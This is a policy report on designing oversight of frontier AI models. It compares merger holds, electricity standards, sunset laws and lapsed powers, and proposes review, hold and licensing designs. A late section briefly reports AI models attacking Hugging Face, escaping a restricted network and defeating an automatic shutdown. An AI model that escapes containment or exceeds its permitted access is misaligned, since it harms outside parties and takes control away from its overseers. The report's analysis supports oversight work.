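| Stage | Number of deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reported the deal | 2,006 | 100% |
| An agency opened an initial investigation | About 190 | 9.7% |
| An agency made a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
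| An agency took enforcement action | 18 | About 0.9% |

The agencies calculate the middle two percentages from a slightly smaller total. At least one of the 18 actions concerned a deal that companies had not reported under the Act.

Few of the 18 cases became long court battles. Seven ended in settlements. Companies restructured four deals to remove the problem and abandoned another four before the government sued. The FTC went to court over the remaining three. The prospect of a lawsuit evidently gives the agencies a lot of influence, though they may also have picked cases they expected to win. The year before, the agencies took 32 actions and settled only two, so how they use the hold depends heavily on who runs them.

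A 30-day limit can still waste time. The American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) explains that the law lets the agencies clear a harmless deal early. They stopped doing so in 2021 and resumed only in February 2025, so harmless deals had to wait the full period in between. Over the rest of that fiscal year they cleared 265 deals early, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 a year in the late 2010s. In-depth investigations often last many months, partly because companies agree to wait longer rather than face a lawsuit.

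The hold's usefulness also depends on what companies tell the agencies at the start. In 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form that required companies to disclose more about their ownership and where they competed with each other. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in February 2026. Companies may now go back to the previous form, which is almost 50 years old and which the agencies say is inadequate for modern mergers.

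For nearly 98% of reported deals, the hold ends without an in-depth investigation, so the system doesn't stall them. Some of the few companies that do face an investigation may drop a lawful deal because they cannot wait for a judge. An understaffed agency could also let harmful mergers through, and the annual figures cannot show how many. A court can sometimes correct that mistake later by making a company sell what it bought. Nobody can recall an AI model once the public has downloaded its weights, so a hold that expires automatically is riskier for AI than for mergers.

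### How electricity standards became binding

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes how the American electricity industry moved in two stages from voluntary standards to binding ones, much as Hassabis proposes for AI tests. After a huge blackout in the north-east in 1965, utilities formed a council in 1968 to agree on how to run their connected grids safely. Only peer pressure and self-interest enforced the council's criteria. A failure at one company could spread to its neighbours, so each had some reason to keep the others careful.

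This became less dependable in the 1990s as utilities began to compete. In December 1997 a panel the council had appointed recommended binding standards, and a task force advising the Energy Department reached the same conclusion. The council redesigned itself on the model of the private regulators in finance, helped draft a law, and in February 1999 approved a text that a broad group of industry organisations supported. Members of Congress put it into several bills, but none passed. The most contentious issue in drafting had been how to divide authority between federal, state and regional bodies.

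On 14 August 2003 another blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of the voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Congress passed the council's text almost word for word in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the electricity market, chose the council's successor to write and enforce the rules. The first 83 binding standards took effect on 4 June 2007, and companies became liable to penalties two weeks later (Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*).

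So the blackout, rather than a planned trigger, led to the second stage, which began nearly four years later. That was 39 years after the council began and almost 10 years after its own panel had asked for the change. The council's president, Rick Sergel, said that month that voluntary guidelines had worked "very well to a point, but they were not enough" (ElectricNet (2007)).

The voluntary stage was still useful. By 2003 the industry had decades of experience in writing standards, and Congress had a finished draft to pass. But in the last years of that stage the council was sidelined, because companies could break its rules without penalty. After 2007 the risk was that enforcement would be too strict. First and Faugust, lawyers at the federal commission, describe a system that began with rigid rules and heavy procedures for every violation and gradually came to focus on the more serious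 risks.

This is one case, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The body wanted the power, much of the industry agreed to it and the technical standards already existed, yet Congress did not act until millions of people had lost electricity. Hassabis's plan sets no date for its mandatory phase, so that phase could also be delayed until after a disaster.

### State sunset laws

A sunset clause closes an agency on a set date unless lawmakers vote to keep it. In theory, this makes them regularly reconsider whether the agency is worth having. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 and that 36 states had some version by 1982. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Common Cause, 1982) reported that a third of the states with such laws had extended them to more agencies.

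Enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded by the 1990s. Some states repealed their laws and others rewrote them. South Dakota had suspended its law as early as 1979 (The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*). Reviewing dozens of agencies took a lot of legislators' time, and many were small licensing boards whose closure would save little money. Members of a licensed trade had good reason to lobby for their board, and few other people cared enough to argue against it.

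Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies scheduled for review, usually every 12 years. The commission's staff study each one and hear from the public, then legislators on the commission recommend whether to keep, change or close it. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews) and to abolish another 54 but move their work elsewhere (about 9%).

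The Texas Lottery Commission closed in 2025, after reviewers found that it had been passive and had no clear plan. Instead of passing a bill to continue it, legislators transferred the lottery to the state's general licensing department. Sunset reviews change agencies more often than they end them. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission says that 80% of its recommendations to legislators since 2001 have become law, but it has an interest in presenting its work as a success, and the figure doesn't measure how important each change was.

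An agency with a sunset date closes unless a new law renews it, so its sunset bill has to pass and attracts other demands. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups have used these bills to make government larger. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, see sunset reviews mainly as a struggle between branches of government. The Mercatus Center, summarizing their study, says a sunset date makes the legislature's threat to close an agency credible, which gives legislators more influence over agencies the executive would otherwise control.

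Some evidence suggests that sunset reviews affect how much states regulate. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which favours smaller government, reports that the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove found that states with sunset provisions tended to have less regulation, and that no other feature of the states' review systems had such a consistent effect. But states that dislike regulation may also be more likely to pass sunset laws. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* says that research on whether these laws work is mixed.

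Sunset reviews have helped most where permanent staff examine each agency and legislators have to vote on specific changes. Without that work, renewal can become a formality, even for an agency that has been stalling. An AI oversight body whose findings annoy powerful companies faces the opposite risk of expiring, because its opponents only need to prevent a renewal vote.

### When Congress lets a power lapse

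Congress created independent counsels in 1978, after President Nixon had dismissed the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A panel of judges chose each counsel to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could remove one only for good cause. The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The independent counsel law first lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans were angry about Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Congress revived it in 1994, with a Democrat in the White House. Kenneth Starr then took over an inquiry into President Clinton's property investments and extended it to the president's affair with an intern, which led to impeachment. By 1999 both parties had suffered from the law, and even Starr told Congress not to renew it. It expired that June, and the Justice Department replaced it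 with rules that let the attorney general choose the investigator.

Counsels had few limits on their time or money, and the expiry date let Congress end the arrangement without passing a repeal, as supporters of expiry dates would want. But the lapse also ended a kind of oversight that officials could not control. It came when politicians were angriest about particular investigations, which is a poor time to judge whether a power is worth having in general.

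The chemical plant security programme lapsed although almost nobody in Congress had voted against it. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had required plants with dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorist attacks, and inspectors checked more than 3,000 sites. In July 2023 the House voted by 409 to 1 to extend the programme. The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if nobody objected, but Senator Rand Paul objected, and the programme's legal authority ended on 28 July without a Senate vote.

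Inspectors could no longer make plants follow their security plans, and companies could no longer use the programme's system to check workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. The chemical industry's main trade association had wanted Congress to renew the programme. The inspectors' authority ended because it reached its expiry date, though nobody had judged that they were doing a bad job.

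Plants could keep operating after the programme lapsed because they did not need its permission. A law that required approval for AI releases would have to specify whether that requirement expired with the reviewer. Otherwise a lapse could block every release, as the empty Ethics Advisory Board blocked federal funding for IVF research.

The drug fee law expires every five years, as the independent counsel law did, but Congress has kept renewing it. A lapse would leave the FDA short of money and drug companies waiting longer for approvals, so both have a strong reason to get the renewal passed. The officials whom independent counsels investigated had a strong reason to let the independent counsel law expire.

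## Options for reviewing frontier models

The record of other overseers supports some design choices for an AI reviewer much better than others. It clearly shows that vacancies and expiry dates can stop a body from working, but not whether the power to block things makes politicians more likely to close a body.

### One finding, four designs

Suppose a developer submits a model 30 days before its planned release. On day 20, the reviewer finds that the model, despite its safeguards, gives serious help to someone planning a biological attack. The developer thinks the finding is exaggerated and still wants to release the model on day 30. The table compares four designs, using invented deadlines.

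| Design | Who acts | By when | If the reviewer is late | If the reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with publication | The reviewer warns the developer, then the public | Public warning by day 25 | The model launches before any warning | The developer loses some customers until the reviewer corrects the warning |
| Duty to reply | The developer's chief executive signs a public reply | Day 27 | The model launches without a reply | The chief executive publishes contrary evidence and launches on time |
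| Time-limited hold | The Commerce Secretary signs a hold at the reviewer's request, and a judge confirms or ends it | Hold by day 22, ruling by day 44 | The model launches, though the Secretary can still restrict it afterwards | The developer loses up to 14 days |
| Full licence | The reviewer refuses a licence, and the developer fixes the model or appeals | Day 30 | The model waits | The model stays off the market until an appeal succeeds or the reviewer changes its mind |

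A reviewer that can only give advice has to warn the public without helping attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what goes into public ratings, what only the developer sees and what the government classifies. In a public rating, the reviewer could report that the safeguards failed against a biological threat without explaining how they failed.

The warning might still not stop the launch. Ombudsmen and safety boards often get cheap changes made, but governments and railways have resisted expensive ones for years. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on publicity to stop a launch, although none of it comes from AI developers. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, but its own managers agreed with the delay.

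A duty to reply makes one person responsible for the decision to go ahead. Anthropic's framework would require each developer to name the officer mainly accountable for its safety framework, and would ban intentionally false or misleading statements about required evaluations. If the chief executive signed a baseless rejection and someone then used the model in an attack, the rejection would be valuable evidence for the victims' lawyers. The law should require the chief executive to sign the reply, because a company could otherwise assign it to someone junior.

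The British pension case suggests that a duty to give good reasons does more to make officials consider the evidence than to change their decisions. The developer should therefore have to state in its reply what it will do about the danger, as well as whether it agrees.

The developer would have two days to correct factual errors in the hold before the Secretary signed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar opportunity in private audits of AI companies. Much of the court case would take place before the planned launch, so a mistaken hold would delay the launch by at most two weeks. If the judge confirmed the hold, it could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary would need new evidence to extend it.

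Merger reviews are good evidence that temporary holds need not stall an industry, but weaker evidence that they catch the harmful cases. If the judge has not ruled by day 44, a model that runs on the developer's own computers could launch. A developer planning to publish a model's weights should have to wait for the ruling, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Allowing any launch without a ruling has a serious weakness, since a slow judge could let a dangerous model reach the public.

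A full licence removes the need to win a court case before the launch date. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether the government should block it. Under a licence, the reviewer has to make that decision every time.

Of these options, the licence also depends most on the quality of the tests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit and say the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so a reviewer granting licences today would still rely partly on the developer's word.

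A licence need not be slow. Research ethics boards with the same power took between one and 535 days to approve the same study. But licensing can fail badly when nobody is there to grant the licence. The Ethics Advisory Board held up federal funding for IVF research for 13 years because it had no members.

### How the FRONTIER Act compares

The most detailed draft of a time-limited hold is in the July text of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). No judge has to confirm the order. In the biological weapons case, it could work like this:

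1. On day 20, the Commerce Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer.
2. By day 30, the developer can ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary has up to 30 days to decide the result, which could take until day 60.
4. By day 65, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. A final order made that day lasts until day 155, unless the Secretary renews it.

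The developer generally could not go to court until the final order, which might come three weeks after the judge's deadline in the table.

Some of the bill's smaller rules are worth copying. An order normally covers modified versions of the model, so the developer could not make small changes and launch it under another name. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which stops officials from extending a weak case indefinitely. The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days.

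The bill's fines may be too low to deter the largest developers. At the maximum of $10 million a day, breaking an order for 30 days would cost $300 million. In the earlier invented example, a month's delay cost $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would launch. The threat of up to 10 years in prison for willfully breaking an order is probably a stronger deterrent.

These terms may change. Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

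### Power and survival over ten years

A weaker reviewer could do more good in the long run if it lasted longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body is certain to operate in its first year and then has a fixed chance of surviving each further year. If developers heed a share *h* of its judgments and its yearly chance of survival is *s*, the expected years of heeded review over a decade are:

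*h* × (1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*⁹)

For an adviser with a 97% chance of surviving each year, the sum in brackets is about 8.75 years. If developers heed 70% of its advice, multiplying by 0.7 gives 6.1 years of heeded review.

| Design | Judgments heeded | Yearly survival | Chance of being open in year ten | Years of heeded review | Years if all have 95% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 70% | 97% | 76% | 6.1 | 5.6 |
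| Time-limited hold | 90% | 95% | 63% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Full block | 100% | 90% | 39% | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The hold does best with the first set of survival rates, but the full block does best when all three bodies are equally likely to survive. The two tie if the full block's yearly survival rate is about 92.5%. The hold therefore does better than the full block only if the stronger power lowers a body's yearly survival rate by more than about two and a half percentage points. None of the survival studies measured that effect.

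Advice does poorly for a different reason, which is that developers are assumed to heed only 70% of it. Even an adviser certain to last all ten years would provide only 7.0 years of heeded review, slightly less than the hold. The 70% figure may be too high, because it is close to the European Ombudsman's overall acceptance rate, which includes many small requests. If developers heeded only 30% of the warnings they strongly opposed, an adviser with a 97% chance of surviving each year would provide 2.6 years of heeded review in those cases.

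The calculation counts a mistaken block as a success if the developer obeys it. It also assumes that a body works at full strength until it closes, but the nuclear safety board lost members and access while it was still open. A fuller comparison would need to include the harm from wrong decisions and some measure of how much a body weakens before it closes.

### Powers at the start

A federal reviewer could spend its early years gathering evidence to guide stronger rules, as Ziosi and colleagues hope California's disclosure law will do. But the electricity industry waited a long time for binding standards. Although that is just one case, it suggests that Congress should use the original law to give the reviewer at least a narrow power to stop a release.

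The reviewer could start with four powers:

- to see models, records and staff;
- to publish its findings;
- to require a signed reply from the developer;
- to request a hold if a model gives serious help with a weapon that could kill many people, or poses a comparable danger.

In a second stage, the reviewer could request a hold whenever a model failed a published safety threshold. In a third stage, developers would need a licence for the most capable models. Lawmakers could apply this requirement first to models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since those releases are the hardest to reverse.

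OpenAI's argument that tests are too immature applies even to the narrow hold, because a poor biological test could stop a safe model. Nguyen and colleagues say any new standards body should state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and a judge would need to know that too. The best answer to OpenAI is that an early mistake would delay the developer by two weeks, while a missed danger could kill many people.

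### When powers should grow or shrink

A reviewer should have to show that its tests work before it gains stronger powers. Its ordinary reviews would provide too few cases to judge this. If it examined 20 models a year and warned about two, one mistaken warning would mean that half were false alarms.

Independent testers could instead give the reviewer 40 extra models a year, plant dangerous faults in half of them, and not tell the reviewer which ones, much as GAO tested ethics boards. The thresholds in the table are invented, except for the 90% target, which matches the FDA's promise on drug reviews.

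| Measure | Condition for more power | Condition for less power |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | At least 90% of reviews on time, two years running | Under 75% on time, two years running |
| Planted faults | Finds at least 18 of 20, two years running | Finds fewer than 15 of 20, two years running |
| False alarms | Flags no more than 2 of 20 sound models, two years running | Flags more than 5 of 20, two years running |
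| Serious incidents | An inquiry finds that a stronger power would probably have prevented the harm | An inquiry finds that the reviewer's use of a power made the harm worse |

The reviewer would have to meet all of the first three conditions to gain power. A reviewer that finds 95% of faults on average would find at least 18 of the 20 in about 92% of years, while one that finds 80% would do so in about 21%. Requiring two such years in a row would cut the weaker reviewer's chance of passing this part to about 4%, while the stronger one would still pass about 85% of the time.

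Faults planted in a model to test a reviewer may be easier to find than faults that arise during training, so a reviewer could pass the test and still miss a real danger. But without planted faults, nobody would know how many dangerous models the reviewer was missing until someone was harmed.

Judging the reviewer on both deadlines and accuracy should make it harder for the reviewer to gain power by rushing. A hostile administration could still understaff the reviewer and then reduce its power for being late. To prevent this, a year should count towards losing power only if the reviewer received its full budget and had enough members to make decisions.

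If someone misuses a model that the reviewer had cleared, it can be hard to tell whether the reviewer needs stronger powers or better tests. Automatically increasing the reviewer's power after every such incident would reward failure, so an incident should instead start a public inquiry with a fixed deadline.

Neither the reviewer nor the developers should certify the results. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This nonprofit could run the planted-fault tests, and GAO could check the figures on deadlines. GAO probably could not order the change in powers itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the head of GAO executive power over budget cuts, because Congress could remove that official.

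The Commerce Secretary could instead have 30 days to certify the results or publish evidence against them, and the change would take effect if the Secretary did neither. A Secretary who opposed the change might still invent reasons to refuse. The law could let a court review those reasons, but court review would make the staged system slower and more political than you would expect from its simple thresholds.

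### Letting a power expire

If Congress wants a sunset clause, it should apply only to the body's added power to hold releases. The reviewer could then still test models and publish warnings after that power expired. The evidence for this approach is fairly strong, because lapses like that of the chemical plant security programme have ended oversight before, though nobody has tested such a limited sunset clause on an AI reviewer.

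The law would also need to settle what happens to unfinished work:

- The reviewer finishes any review under way, but can no longer request a hold.
- A hold that a judge has confirmed runs to its end date, and nobody can renew it.
- A judge can still rule on a hold signed before the power expired.
- A safety condition on a released model stays in force until its own end date, which can be no more than a year away.
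- If developers need a licence to release a model, that requirement ends when the power to grant licences does.

The last rule would prevent a repeat of the IVF board's vacancy, but it would let Congress end licensing by doing nothing. A developer might hold back a risky model until the licence requirement expired. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting the expiry date soon after a new Congress begins, which would give members most of a two-year term to correct an accidental lapse.

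Clearances should expire too. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the reviewer cleared a model because a classifier blocked questions about weapons, removing the classifier would end the clearance.

The power to hold releases also needs supporters who would lose something if it expired. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a House discussion draft from June that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Congress could make any limit on state law expire on the same day as the reviewer's power to hold releases. Developers that wanted a single set of national rules would then have a reason to support renewing both, much as drug companies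 support renewing the FDA's fees.

But some developers might prefer to lose both, especially if few states had strict laws. The drug fee law is encouraging, but drug companies lose more from slower reviews than AI developers would lose if a power to block them expired.

### Money, staff and members

The FDA's experience is good evidence that a reviewer with deadlines needs enough staff to meet them. Congress could fund the reviewer by charging each large developer a fixed fee. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so a budget of $100 million a year would cost each about $20 million. Congress should set the fee for several years, and the fee should not depend on how many models the reviewer clears.

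Even a fixed fee could make the reviewer reluctant to upset the companies that pay it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Ordinary government funding avoids this problem but is easier for Congress to cut. If developers pay, Nguyen and colleagues would put the money and access to models in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

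The reviewer's deadlines should begin only once it has money and staff. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, says the office would also have to set up confidential channels for reports from developers within that time. Tying the deadlines to funding would let an administration delay the work by withholding money, so the law should also set a final date, perhaps two years after it passes.

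Government employees could do most of the early testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that they must, because there is not yet a market of independent private testers. ARI would let approved private firms take over gradually, while the government kept the authority to act if they failed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few developers, government testing could also be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. However, the government would find it difficult to match AI companies' pay.

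The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it risky to rely on board members whom the president cannot fire. One response is to have a five-member board run the tests and publish the results, while the Commerce Secretary decides whether to order a hold. This division might let the board's members keep some protection from dismissal, though the Court left that question open.

The FRONTIER Act separates the roles less cleanly. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who oversees the verifiers, and could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The two might rarely disagree in public.

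If the Secretary refused the board's request for a hold, the Secretary should have to publish the reasons within three days and send them to Congress. This would at least make any favouritism easier to spot. Critics could fairly object that a politician would still make the final decision, unless the law also let a state attorney general ask a judge for a hold.

The nuclear safety board and the IVF board provide strong evidence that a law needs a plan for empty seats, but they do not show which plan works best. One option is to let three of the five members form a quorum and let members whose terms have ended stay for up to a year until replaced. If the board still fell below three, its remaining members or its senior staff could continue to publish findings and request holds. The Secretary and a judge would still have to agree before a hold lasted, though some people will object to giving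 unelected staff these powers.

### Appeals and emergency orders

In the hold design, the government has to persuade a judge, so the developer does not need to sue. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the department's own hearing, where "adequate evidence" is enough. A developer that then went to court would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is hard.

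In the hold design, reliable tests that show a serious possibility of mass harm should be enough for the judge to confirm a hold, even if the judge is not certain that the model would cause a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would send all cases to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would let its judges build experience. They could also appoint experts with security clearances. Even so, judges often defer to officials on national security, so confirmation could become a formality.

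Emergencies after release need faster action. If someone found a way past the safeguards of a model that millions of people were using, the Secretary could order a restriction the same day. The Secretary would have to give the developer written reasons at once and ask a judge to confirm the order within 14 days. Anthropic's framework contains a similar provisional remedy.

The public should learn of the order promptly too. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to notify Congress of every emergency order within three days, but requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order could therefore run for 45 days and lapse without being published. A short notice could name the developer and the type of danger without explaining how to exploit the fault.

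An emergency order also works only if the developer can carry it out, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action.

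If Congress passed both bills as drafted, two departments could claim emergency powers over the same model. The FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, and only a law that expressly referred to this rule could override it. Congress would have to decide which department was in charge. One clear procedure would protect developers from a repeat of the June shutdown, but it could slow the response if the department in charge ignored a real threat.

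### Models used only inside the company

A review that begins 30 days before public release would miss models that a company never releases. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and escaped a restricted network while the company was still developing them. Those incidents are strong evidence that internal models can cause harm outside the company, though they do not show that an outside reviewer would have prevented the harm.

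Several proposals would also cover models that have not been publicly released. Anthropic's would require developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development or internal use. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to that bill.

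OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use. Congress could require every large developer to notify the reviewer at that point, and earlier if a model still in training passed a dangerous capability threshold. The reviewer would then check the developer's monitoring and network controls, and could hold unannounced shutdown drills. The developer's own staff would still have to stop a fast-moving escape like the one in September.

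A hold on an internal model could be narrower than a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can cover particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. The Secretary could cut off a model's internet access, for example, while engineers continued to study it offline.

Developers have good reasons to resist this kind of access. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The reviewer could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' premises and never holding copies of the weights. Its staff would still know a great deal about unreleased systems, and some may later want jobs at a rival company. They would need security checks and a waiting period before taking such jobs, which would make scarce experts even harder to recruit.
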